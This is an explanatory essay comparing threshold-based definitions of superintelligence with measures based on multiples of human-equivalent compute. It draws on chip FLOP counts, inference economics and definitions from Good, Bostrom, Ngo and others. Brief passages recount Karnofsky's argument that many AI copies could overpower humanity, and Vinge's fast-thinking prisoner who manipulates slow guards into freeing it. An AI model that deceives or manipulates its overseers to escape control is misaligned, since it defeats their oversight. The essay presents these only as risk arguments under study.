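# Measuring an AI's advantage over humans: a threshold in intelligence or a multiple of human-equivalent computing power

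## The two ways of measuring, and the units they use

Forecasters, AI companies and governments often have to say how far an advanced AI system is ahead of people, and they do it in two ways. One is to say that the system has passed a threshold in intelligence, which is roughly what "superintelligence" means. The other is to say that its thinking is equivalent to that of a certain number of people, which they often calculate by dividing the system's computing power by an estimate of a human brain's. The two methods can give quite different results for the same system.

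Suppose a data centre holds 100,000 AI chips, all running copies of one model that is about as able as a skilled software engineer. Somebody who measures by intelligence would probably deny that this is a superintelligence, even if the owner bought a million more chips, because no copy can do anything a good engineer couldn't. Somebody who counts people may call it 100,000 engineers, because one such chip does about 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate of the brain's computation. That figure is rough because it comes from the hardware alone, and the chips may be able to run many more or far fewer copies. It is also defensible to reject both descriptions, since neither conveys that the building contains a great many equally skilled workers running at a speed their owner can choose.

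On the threshold view, an AI's advantage is best described by whether it has passed some level of intelligence, and on the multiple view, by how many people's thinking it equals. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) contains an argument of each sort. The essay first summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI vastly more intelligent than people could overpower them. Karnofsky then argues that several hundred million AIs of merely human ability could also do so if they worked together.

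### What depends on the choice

A threshold forecast predicts the date of an event. One such event in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* is the arrival of an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasters moved their median dates for it (the dates by which they give even odds) about a year and a half earlier. A multiple forecast is a curve of computing power over time, and the curve need not have any special point on it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If one chip counts as one person, OpenAI's machines went from about 100,000 people's worth of thinking to 1.7 million in two years.

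Buying twice as many chips doubles an AI's advantage if the advantage is measured as a multiple of human-equivalent computing power. Running the same model on those extra chips doesn't bring it any closer to a threshold in intelligence, although the owner might use them to train a better model.

Rules for AI companies can follow either view, and in November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed one based on thresholds. AI labs would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, and a limit on perplexity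 alone would let a lab run as many copies of a model below the limit as it had chips for. A threshold also requires a way to test whether a model has passed it, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

### Operations, chips and years

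A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures a rate, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. The numbers are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^17 is two orders of magnitude more than 10^15.

The usual yardstick among chips is the H100, which NVIDIA (2022) announced as a data-centre chip for AI. How fast it is depends on the precision of the arithmetic, meaning how many binary digits each number takes up, since the chip gets through short numbers more quickly. NVIDIA's product specification lists 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. Both figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut that works only when zeros fall in a regular pattern in the model, and without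 it, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page notes, the values are half. So an ordinary H100 calculation runs at up to about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 2 × 10^15 at 8 bits. (The number 1,979 turns up in both columns, once with sparsity at 16 bits and once without it at 8, and a reader who takes the wrong one is out by a factor of two.)

Companies use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does this by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's. Epoch AI (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit compares only theoretical peak rates, so two fleets with the same count can differ in memory and in the connections between chips, which both affect how well a model runs. The world's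 stock has passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so the imaginary data centre is less than one per cent of it.

A year has 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 = 31,536,000 seconds, or about 3 × 10^7. One H100 running flat out at 16 bits therefore does about

10^15 FLOP/s × 3 × 10^7 s = 3 × 10^22 FLOP

in a year. That amount is a chip-year. The data centre with 100,000 chips could do 3 × 10^27 FLOP a year. Chips in use rarely run flat out, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At a third of its peak, an H100 does about 10^22 FLOP a year, a convenient number to remember.

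### Training and inference

Developers use this computation for training and inference. Before a model can do any work, training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it does well on a large body of data. Inference is running the finished model, and the total computation it uses grows with every question people ask and every copy that runs.

Training has two main stages. A model first learns to predict text, and then reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for good results) teaches it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures only the first stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and this is a problem for anyone who wants to use it as a threshold.

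Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At 10^22 FLOP per chip per year, one H100 would need 10,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The 100,000 in the data centre would need about five weeks, and the owner could use them for something else for the rest of the year.

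Many large headcounts come from dividing the compute used to train a model by the compute needed to run it. Karnofsky assumed that the first human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The training compute could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each. With 10^26 FLOP of training, the same division gives 10^12 seconds, or only about 32,000 years. The models are different, and nobody has shown that a human-level one would need 10^14 FLOP/s to run, but Karnofsky's number depends heavily on the assumed size of the training run. Any large number of copies now would come from the size of the chip fleets. 1.74 million H100-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each could run about 17 million copies at Karnofsky's rate.

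Even that figure is too high for what OpenAI had running at the end of 2025, since no company uses all its chips for inference. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 computation to run models for users and the other half for research and development.

### Speed, copies and ability

An AI's owner can use more chips to run each copy faster, run more copies, or train a more capable model. Discussions of "more compute" often don't distinguish between these uses.

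Copies are the easiest unit to understand. Carl Shulman pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 that software costs almost nothing to duplicate, so the number of copies depends on the hardware. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, each as fast as before.

Speed is harder to increase. Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) explains why AIs are much slower than a chip's clock speed suggests. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chip must carry out something like 200 large matrix multiplications in sequence, and each takes about 100 microseconds if it is to make good use of the chip. That comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. This is perhaps 20 words a second, against one for a person typing quickly, which is an advantage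 of 1.3 orders of magnitude. Some people have argued that AIs must think millions of times faster than brains, an advantage of seven orders of magnitude, because a chip's clock ticks about 10^9 times a second and a neuron fires between 1 and 100 times.

The owner can run fewer but faster copies by spreading each copy over several chips. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil 2025) gives formulas for this tradeoff. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. To write one token, an H100 has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory, and in that time it can do enough arithmetic to advance about 295 separate texts by one token each. If sixteen chips share the model, each reads only a sixteenth of it, but the chips have to exchange results 320 times per token (four times in each of the model's 80 layers), and each exchange takes about 6 microseconds. On 100,000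 chips, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| | One chip per group | Sixteen chips per group |
|---|---|---|
| Time per token | 70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s = 21 ms | 1.3 ms reading + 1.9 ms exchanging = 3.2 ms |
| Speed of each text | 48 tokens/s | 310 tokens/s |
| Texts in progress at once | 100,000 × 295 = 29.5 million | 6,250 × 295 = 1.8 million |
| Output of all chips together | 1.4 billion tokens/s | 0.57 billion tokens/s |

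Each text goes six and a half times faster, but the data centre produces about 40 per cent as much. With many more than sixteen chips per group, the exchanges take longer than the extra sharing saves, so spending more on this hardware doesn't make the model much faster. Erdil calls this version of the calculation crude, and it ignores the memory that each text in progress needs, but its result was within about a factor of two of the fastest speeds that companies then offered on Nvidia chips. We therefore can't say how many workers a data centre is equivalent to without first choosing a speed.

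The multiple view directly counts both the number of copies and their speed. A copy that thinks ten times as fast as a person does ten hours of human thinking in an hour, so it counts as ten people, and the total is the number of copies times their speed. However, one fast mind may not be as useful as ten minds doing the same amount of thinking.

A multiple of human-equivalent computing power does not, by itself, capture an increase in ability. Suppose the owner replaces the engineer-level model with one that can solve problems no engineer can. The chips are the same, so the number of brain-equivalents (computing power divided by the estimate for one brain) stays at 100,000. The number of copies may even fall. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so if the better model has ten times as many parameters, the same chips can run only about a tenth as many copies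 at the same speed, and the upgrade looks like a loss of nine workers in ten. To count it as a gain, someone who holds the multiple view has to assume how many ordinary workers one better worker is worth. "Effective compute", which multiplies physical computation by the gains from better algorithms, includes an assumption of this kind because it treats a better algorithm as if it were more chips. That is reasonable if the older model could have done the same task with more computation, but doubtful if it could not have done the task at all.

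Some definitions avoid the problem by setting each quantity separately. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as a system with which a company could use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. A company with 1,000 engineers could run 30,000 such agents, which would do as much coding as 900,000 people as good as its best engineer. The agents must also be able to do the tasks that the human researchers can do, so a system that fails at the hardest of these is not a superhuman coder, however many agents the company runs.

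## Superintelligence as a level of intelligence

AI 2027 defines a "superhuman coder" by number of copies, speed and level of skill. Most definitions of superintelligence compare the AI with one person and leave out the number of copies, and many leave out speed as well.

### Comparing an AI with one person

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the earliest well-known definition in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which describes an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives a more formal version, in which a machine is superintelligent if and only if its intelligence far surpasses every human's in every intellectual domain. The machine must outdo the best person in each field, such as the best mathematician at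 mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels, and it does not qualify if anyone can keep up with it in even one field.

Later definitions are a little more lenient. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) requires an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they don't qualify. Bostrom did not regard them as intellects, and they do worse than one brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation. By this standard, the data centre full of engineer-level copies is more like an engineering firm than a superintelligence.

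Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the phrase "virtually all domains of interest" instead of "practically every field". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) contrasts a superintelligence with a "savant", a system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. In the paper's illustration, an imaginary superintelligence is ahead of people in 17 of 20 domains, so the author apparently accepts 85 per cent as "virtually all".

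*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, ranks AI systems by percentiles of human performance. A "Competent" AI does at least as well as the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. The top level, "Superhuman", outperforms 100 per cent of humans. The paper gives the protein-folding program AlphaFold as an example of a narrow system that is superhuman at one task. Artificial superintelligence is superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

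Morris and colleagues don't require any particular margin over humans. An AI that only just beat the best person at each task would reach their top level, but it wouldn't "far surpass" anybody, as Good's definition requires. The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a huge margin in 2010. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes his "AI++" as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Two forecasters who both predict "superintelligence by 2030" could therefore be predicting very different things.

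### Three claims that "threshold" can make

Some thresholds are only convenient lines on a continuous scale, like the legal age of adulthood. The percentiles in *Levels of AGI* are such lines, since nothing special needs to happen to a system between the 98th percentile and the 99th. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explicitly treat intelligence as a continuum. They define superintelligence by comparison with large groups of experts and only need it to be far above AGI, so they don't try to locate either point exactly.

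Other people mean that ability itself jumps, so that a small further change to a system lets it do many things it could not do before. Bostrom calls the result "quality superintelligence". According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, this is an intellect that can carry out tasks that people in practice can't, and Bostrom explains it by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals.

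The third possibility is that ability rises smoothly but its consequences change abruptly at some level. A river can rise a centimetre an hour all day and do no damage until it reaches the top of its bank. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* argues that its names for levels of AI, though simplifications, correspond to crucial thresholds in AI's effects on society.

The usual candidate for such a point is the one at which AI can do AI research unaided. Good's argument was that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares this to a nuclear pile, which goes critical when somebody adds enough identical uranium bricks. Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to k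 further improvements. One improvement then brings

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

improvements in all. If k is 0.9 the total is 10, and if k is 0.99 it is 100. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A change in k from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore separates a process that dies out from one that continues until something else stops it, and nothing in the AI's ability needs to jump for this to happen. (In reality k would change along the way, for example because the easy improvements run out.)

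Yudkowsky thinks that Good's starting point, a machine better than everybody at everything, is far above what an intelligence explosion needs. If he is right, the threshold for starting one comes well before superintelligence. The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that the argument is circular, since human-level intelligence may not be enough to design the machine that starts the process. Ten years later, this is becoming measurable. Genewein and colleagues write that AI has only just begun to automate AI research, and that nobody knows at what point frictions will slow the process.

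Someone who prefers to measure an AI's advantage as a number of people can accept that the threshold is a line drawn for convenience, or that it marks a change in consequences. Enough engineer-level copies might also push k past 1, and Yudkowsky allows that vastly more computing power could do it. But if ability jumps at the threshold, a headcount misses the most important fact about the AI.

### From apes to humans

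The main argument for a jump is that one has already happened. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) quotes a short version from Anders Sandberg, who wrote that "a tiny increment in problem-solving ability and group coordination" is why humans left the other apes behind. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. The brains of chimpanzees and humans differ little in size and design.
2. Humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees.
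3. So a small improvement in a mind can lead to an enormous increase in what it achieves.
4. Human minds are not close to any limit, so a further small improvement could do the same again.
5. No number of lesser minds can make up for a difference of this kind, however fast they run.

Yudkowsky says that no number of chimpanzees can match one human's intellectual output. He writes the general rule as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality", meaning that a fixed amount of computing power achieves least when used for more minds, more when used for larger or faster ones, and most when used for better-designed ones. He offers this informally and says he doesn't have enough data to put numbers on it.

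The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had made the same point about speed with a thought experiment. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. Vinge then imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. At a million times the normal rate, a thousand years of a dog's life would take about nine hours, but Vinge doubted that those years would add up to any human insight. Rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might produce a different result.

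Vinge thought that even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. A prisoner whose guards thought a million times more slowly would have a year to plan for every 32 seconds of the guards' time, and would in time come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. So an AI with a human sort of mind could cross a threshold in consequences through speed alone.

### Size, culture and what evolution selected for

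The first step depends on what counts as "a little". A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who developed a way to count a brain's cells by dissolving it and counting the nuclei, found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and estimated that a chimpanzee's has about 28 billion. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Primate brains pack neurons more tightly than rodent brains do, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

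These counts support the claim that the two brains have much the same design, although they can't rule out important differences in wiring. They fit less well with Yudkowsky's view that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in the brain's algorithms. He argues that organs can change size quickly when selection favours it, so if quadrupling the size of the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like relative of ours, had been enough to make a human, evolution would have got there much sooner. But he also notes that the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and Herculano-Houzel has argued that our ancestors couldn't feed so many neurons until they learned to cook. A shortage of food would explain the delay without any change in the brain's algorithms.

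If brain size were the main reason humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees, AI developers should have seen some jumps in ability by now as their models grew. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. A model four times as large is usually trained on about four times as much data, so training it takes about 16 times the computation, or two years of growth at that rate. In ten years, developers have therefore made roughly five increases in model size, each proportionally as large as the increase from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. Their models have improved enormously, but scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it) have mostly predicted the gains well. This is only moderate evidence against a jump, because a particular ability could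 still improve suddenly while overall performance improves smoothly, and parameters are not neurons.

The difference in achievement also probably does not come from the brain alone. Yudkowsky quotes a list of turning points by the economist Robin Hanson, which dates humans to about 2 million years ago, farming to about 10,000 years ago and industry to about 200 years ago. Farming and everything since, including the H100, falls within the last half of one per cent of that time, and Yudkowsky concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in the recent past. Most of the gap opened up between people with roughly the same brains as ours and their descendants, who had inherited more knowledge. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) says that our cognitive abilities give us the power to transform the world collectively, and in the context of a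 culture and technology that we inherit.

Someone who believes in the jump can reply that chimpanzees have had the same 2 million years and accumulated very little, so the capacity for culture was itself the jump. This seems right, but it makes the fourth step harder to defend. Yudkowsky lists as an open problem how to divide the credit between humans' greater individual intelligence and a "one-time qualitative gain from being able to accumulate knowledge". A species can gain that capacity only once, and language models already start from much of what people have written down. AIs might make a second gain of the same sort, because an AI can copy what it has learned to other AIs exactly, as Genewein and colleagues point out, whereas people have to teach one another. However, that would be an advantage of a population of AIs, not a level of intelligence that any one of them had reached.

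The AI researcher Paul Christiano explains the apparent jump differently. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he argued that evolution selects for surviving offspring, and for most of its history hardly selected for general reasoning or the ability to develop technology. Chimpanzees are bad at these things because evolution had hardly selected for them, so we can infer little from their performance about what a brain of that size could do. Once selection did favour general ability, progress was fairly continuous. AI developers select for usefulness at every step, so an AI comparable to a chimpanzee would already be quite useful, and usefulness would not rise suddenly from near zero.

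Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines this reply, which depends partly on whether developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their systems. If they overlook one, as evolution overlooked culture for so long, ability could still jump when they find it. A comment on Ngo's piece answers that what evolution and developers are looking for matters more than how well they search. Culture is useful but doesn't immediately help an animal leave more offspring. People who judge their AIs by usefulness would notice it even if they searched as blindly as evolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that even Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress, put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

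Christiano's argument is about how quickly intelligence increased from apes to humans. It doesn't affect the fifth step, because a crowd of chimpanzees can't do physics whether humans gained that ability suddenly or over a million years of steady improvement. The threshold view requires that minds at one level can do things that no number of minds at a much lower level can do, but it doesn't strictly require a sudden jump between the levels. If intelligence increases smoothly between them, the exact position of the threshold is a matter of convenience.

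### Are people already universal?

There are good reasons to think that minds much better than ours are possible. Carlsmith lists constraints on the brain that don't apply to every possible system, including its cell count, energy supply, signal speed and memory. Yudkowsky points out that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* considers the opposite view, that machines will level out at about human intelligence. That might happen if each activity in which machines beat people were matched by another in which people beat machines, but the view gets harder to defend each time machines overtake people in a new activity.

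The physicist David Deutsch would accept much of this but deny that there is another level above us. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", by analogy with universality in computing. Any ordinary computer, even a slow laptop, can run any program that a data centre can, if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that people, unlike other animals, have a similarly universal ability to create explanations, so a person can in principle understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, an AI could exceed us only in speed and memory, and we could increase our own with the help of machines.

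Deutsch can agree with Vinge that speeding up a dog's mind wouldn't produce human insight, because a dog isn't a universal explainer. But it doesn't follow that anything could surpass people the way people surpass dogs. If Deutsch is right, strong superhumanity doesn't exist, and this is much less of a problem for the multiple view, which can measure the advantage of a faster human-like mind.

The difficulty is that people may never do what they can do in principle. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any calculation that a chip can. But working at one operation a second, without sleep, they would need about 32 million years to do the 10^15 operations that an H100 does in one second. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) makes a similar point, that computers can run any algorithm a human uses, while humans can't emulate some of the algorithms that computers run. *AI Must Embrace Specialization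 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further, describing human intelligence as a collection of specialized abilities shaped by constraints and selection rather than a "universal competence engine".

Finding an explanation is also harder than understanding it afterwards. Two minds might both be able to understand a theory, but if one makes better guesses and needs a thousand attempts to find it while the other needs 10^20, only the first will ever find it. Deutsch could reply that good guessing is a kind of knowledge, which people can learn, and that they can give the tedious part of the search to a computer. Perhaps they can, given centuries. But over the few years that matter for a forecast or a safety rule, a large enough difference in speed, memory and guessing has the same effect as a difference in kind. Someone could still express that difference as a multiple of human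 ability, but the multiple might be 10^17, which is so large that it would hardly describe the AI.

### What a usable test would need

Forecasters and regulators who rely on a threshold need a test that shows when an AI has crossed it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grades definitions of AGI on whether anybody could test them, and gives only partial credit to those based on matching or exceeding human performance. These definitions don't specify the tasks, how to combine the scores or what counts as success, so someone who makes a claim can widen or narrow the set of tasks afterwards.

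The test must also specify which humans the AI has to beat. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined comparison group. Morris and colleagues partly address this by comparing an AI only with people who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English excludes adults who can't read it. Their top level, "outperforms 100% of humans", is very hard to establish by sampling because the sample may miss the best people, though it is easy in chess, where everybody knows who the champion is. Suppose an AI beats all of 100 randomly chosen experts. If 3 per cent of experts were better than the AI, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.97^100, or about 5 per cent. So the result gives reasonable confidence only that fewer than 3 per cent are better, which in a profession of a million people could still be nearly 30,000.

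Morris and colleagues don't propose a benchmark, and they hesitate to say what share of tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100 per cent, and they want testers to keep adding new tasks. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier, because testers only have to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

Some later work does supply a score. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides human cognition into the abilities that psychologists distinguish, such as long-term memory storage. It tests an AI on each ability and combines the results into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. The AI systems of 2025 could solve roughly half of the tests. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly starts from a list of human abilities that an AGI should match. Both approaches suit a threshold at human level. But a score of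 100 per cent on the first means AGI, so its scale cannot measure superintelligence.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) has an explicit rule for superintelligence, although its opponents are teams of experts. For each family of tasks, the testers take the AI's average lead and divide it by the standard error:

m = average lead ÷ (standard deviation of the leads ÷ √number of tasks)

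To pass, the AI must reach a set value of m in every family, show accelerating self-improvement, and get near-perfect scores for coordination and for acting in the physical world. However, m measures how sure we are that the AI is ahead rather than how far ahead it is. If the AI leads by an average of 1 point with a standard deviation of 10, m is 1 on 100 tasks and 10 on 10,000 tasks. If the required value were 2, the same AI would fail the short test and pass the long one, with a lead that neither Good nor Bostrom would have called superintelligence.

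People also perform better as their tools improve, which raises the threshold for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, humans could reach superintelligent performance on any task by building a superintelligence and asking it. They avoid this problem by limiting the humans in their comparison to the technology of 2010.

A threshold defined by an AI's consequences can be tested more directly. To find out whether AI can do AI research unaided, a company could take its human researchers off some projects for several months and see whether the work continued at the same pace. Nobody would have to decide who counts as the best human or how many domains make up "virtually all". But the test would give little of the warning that the threshold was meant to provide, because a company that passed it would already have an AI that can do AI research unaided.

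## Superintelligence as the number of people an AI can out-think

A threshold based on one person puts very different AIs in the same category. An AI that narrowly beats the best chemist passes it, and so does one that could outdo all the world's chemists working together. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed distinguishing such systems by comparing an AI with people who have limited time, and then with groups of people.

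### Time and the number of people

Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The limit applies only to the people. As Ngo confirmed in the discussion below the post, the AI may take as long as it needs. The tasks get harder as t increases:

| Time t | Tasks on which the AI must beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects in pictures |
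| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | Reviewing scientific papers, negotiating business deals |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | Almost everything |

Ngo stops at a year because people can nearly always divide a longer project, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, into parts that can be done without understanding the whole. He compares AIs with experts because most people have little experience with most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess or programming doesn't mean much.

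Ngo adds a variable for the number of people to describe AIs beyond human level. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year.

The second number replaces a single scale with two, time and the number of people. For each length of time, there is a largest group that an AI can beat. One AI might beat any 1,000 people at a day's work but lose to a single expert who has a year, while another does the reverse, in which case neither AI is ahead overall. A count of human thinking would treat 365 people working for a day as equal to one person working for a year, since both come to 365 days of work. They are far apart on Ngo's two scales, because the one person has time to learn the subject and the 365 people don't.

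In 2023, Ngo thought that existing AIs were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs, all with n = 1. AIs have improved a lot since then, but Genewein and colleagues still describe current models as superhuman in many respects and not yet general enough to be AGI. So it is easier to place them on the surface for one kind of task than for "most cognitive tasks". For software engineering, one copy of the model in the imaginary data centre would be at about n = 1 for as long as it can keep up with a good engineer. All 100,000 copies together might be anywhere from n = 1 to well over 100,000, depending on how well they cooperate.

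The second axis, the number of people an AI can out-think, runs from 1 to 8 billion, a range of almost ten orders of magnitude. *Four Phases of AGI* uses big companies and governments as reference points, which have between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions of staff. An AI that can outcompete any individual may therefore still be a long way from outcompeting society.

Some readers of Ngo's post objected that the time limit ignores what experts learned before they started the task. For example, the physicist Ed Witten can answer in one second questions about string theory that were far beyond any AI in 2023, but only after many years of work. Ngo replied that choosing questions one expert happens to have been studying isn't a fair comparison, and that a task requiring a month of new research counts as a one-month task. Another reader pointed out that it takes more than a year to become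 a surgeon or to learn higher mathematics from scratch, so an AI could be a 1-year AGI and still be unable to learn a new profession. This objection is harder to answer, because twelve students can't finish a medical degree in a twelfth of the time by dividing it among themselves. A definition that covers this kind of learning has to give people more than a year.

### A research field working for ten years

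Genewein and colleagues give people longer. Their report for Google DeepMind defines an artificial superintelligence as at least a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of an entire research field or a large corporation. The experts work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. The system must outperform them on virtually all kinds of task and in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". With a factor of 10, the AI would have one year to do better than 20,000 experts who put in 200,000 person-years of work.

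The group of 20,000 experts is much smaller than Ngo's 8 billion people, but it has ten years to work instead of one. An AI could pass either test and fail the other. If a problem takes ten years because each step depends on the last, the experts might solve it in a decade even though all of humanity couldn't solve it in a year.

The researchers chose a group of people as the comparison because a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies of one model, as today's chatbots do. It would then be unclear whether to compare it with one person or with many, but the choice doesn't matter if the bar is high enough. They set the bar for AGI far lower, at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. An AI that matched but did not surpass human experts at a broad range of tasks would be somewhere between the two.

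The people are limited to the technology of 2010 so that they can't just build a superintelligence and ask it. The real field of AI started with that technology and had nothing close to a superintelligence by 2020, which suggests that the people's ten years wouldn't be enough to build one. A fixed date also keeps the standard from rising as people's tools improve. But the comparison becomes less relevant over time. An AI could beat any research field of 2010 and still be less capable than the same field today, whose members have much better software and AI assistants.

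Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which an AI would be superintelligent if it did practically as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. They rejected this partly because the bar might be far higher, since people and AI together could keep getting better results than the AI alone long after it had overtaken every group of unaided experts. They also thought the name would mislead people, because even if nobody could contribute any useful thinking, people would still have to use the AI to produce things that people want.

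### Definitions that count copies and set a speed

Other definitions describe the AI itself, by how many copies there are and how fast they work. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. A collective superintelligence is many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation in many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom excluded companies in 1998, but the 2014 definition allows something like a company to be superintelligent, provided it is much more capable than any existing company.

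Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", the "powerful AI" described in the first section, combines all three forms, since its millions of copies are both faster and smarter than people. Even a million copies at ten times human speed would do 10 million years of work in a year, 50 times as much as Google DeepMind's 20,000 experts do in ten. If the copies cooperated well, they would probably meet that definition of superintelligence for any problem that more and better thinking can solve. But some problems also involve waiting. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, adding more geniuses won't finish it in one. Genewein and colleagues recognise that physical experiments would hold up AI researchers, so their factor of ten can't apply to every task.

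AI 2027's definition of a "superhuman coder" has the most precise numbers, but it covers only the coding involved in AI research. It requires an agent to finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. An agent that thought 100 times as fast could qualify even if it wasted most of its effort, and so could one that thought only ten times as fast but needed far fewer attempts. The definition therefore combines a number of copies, which depends on the hardware and the model, with a speed measured by completed tasks.

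The same forecasters now use a milestone with no numbers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than go back to writing code without AI. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, calls the superhuman coder "similar but somewhat stronger". For superintelligence, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) again compares AI with individuals, requiring it to be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

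| Definition | Copies | Speed | People the AI must beat |
|---|---|---|---|
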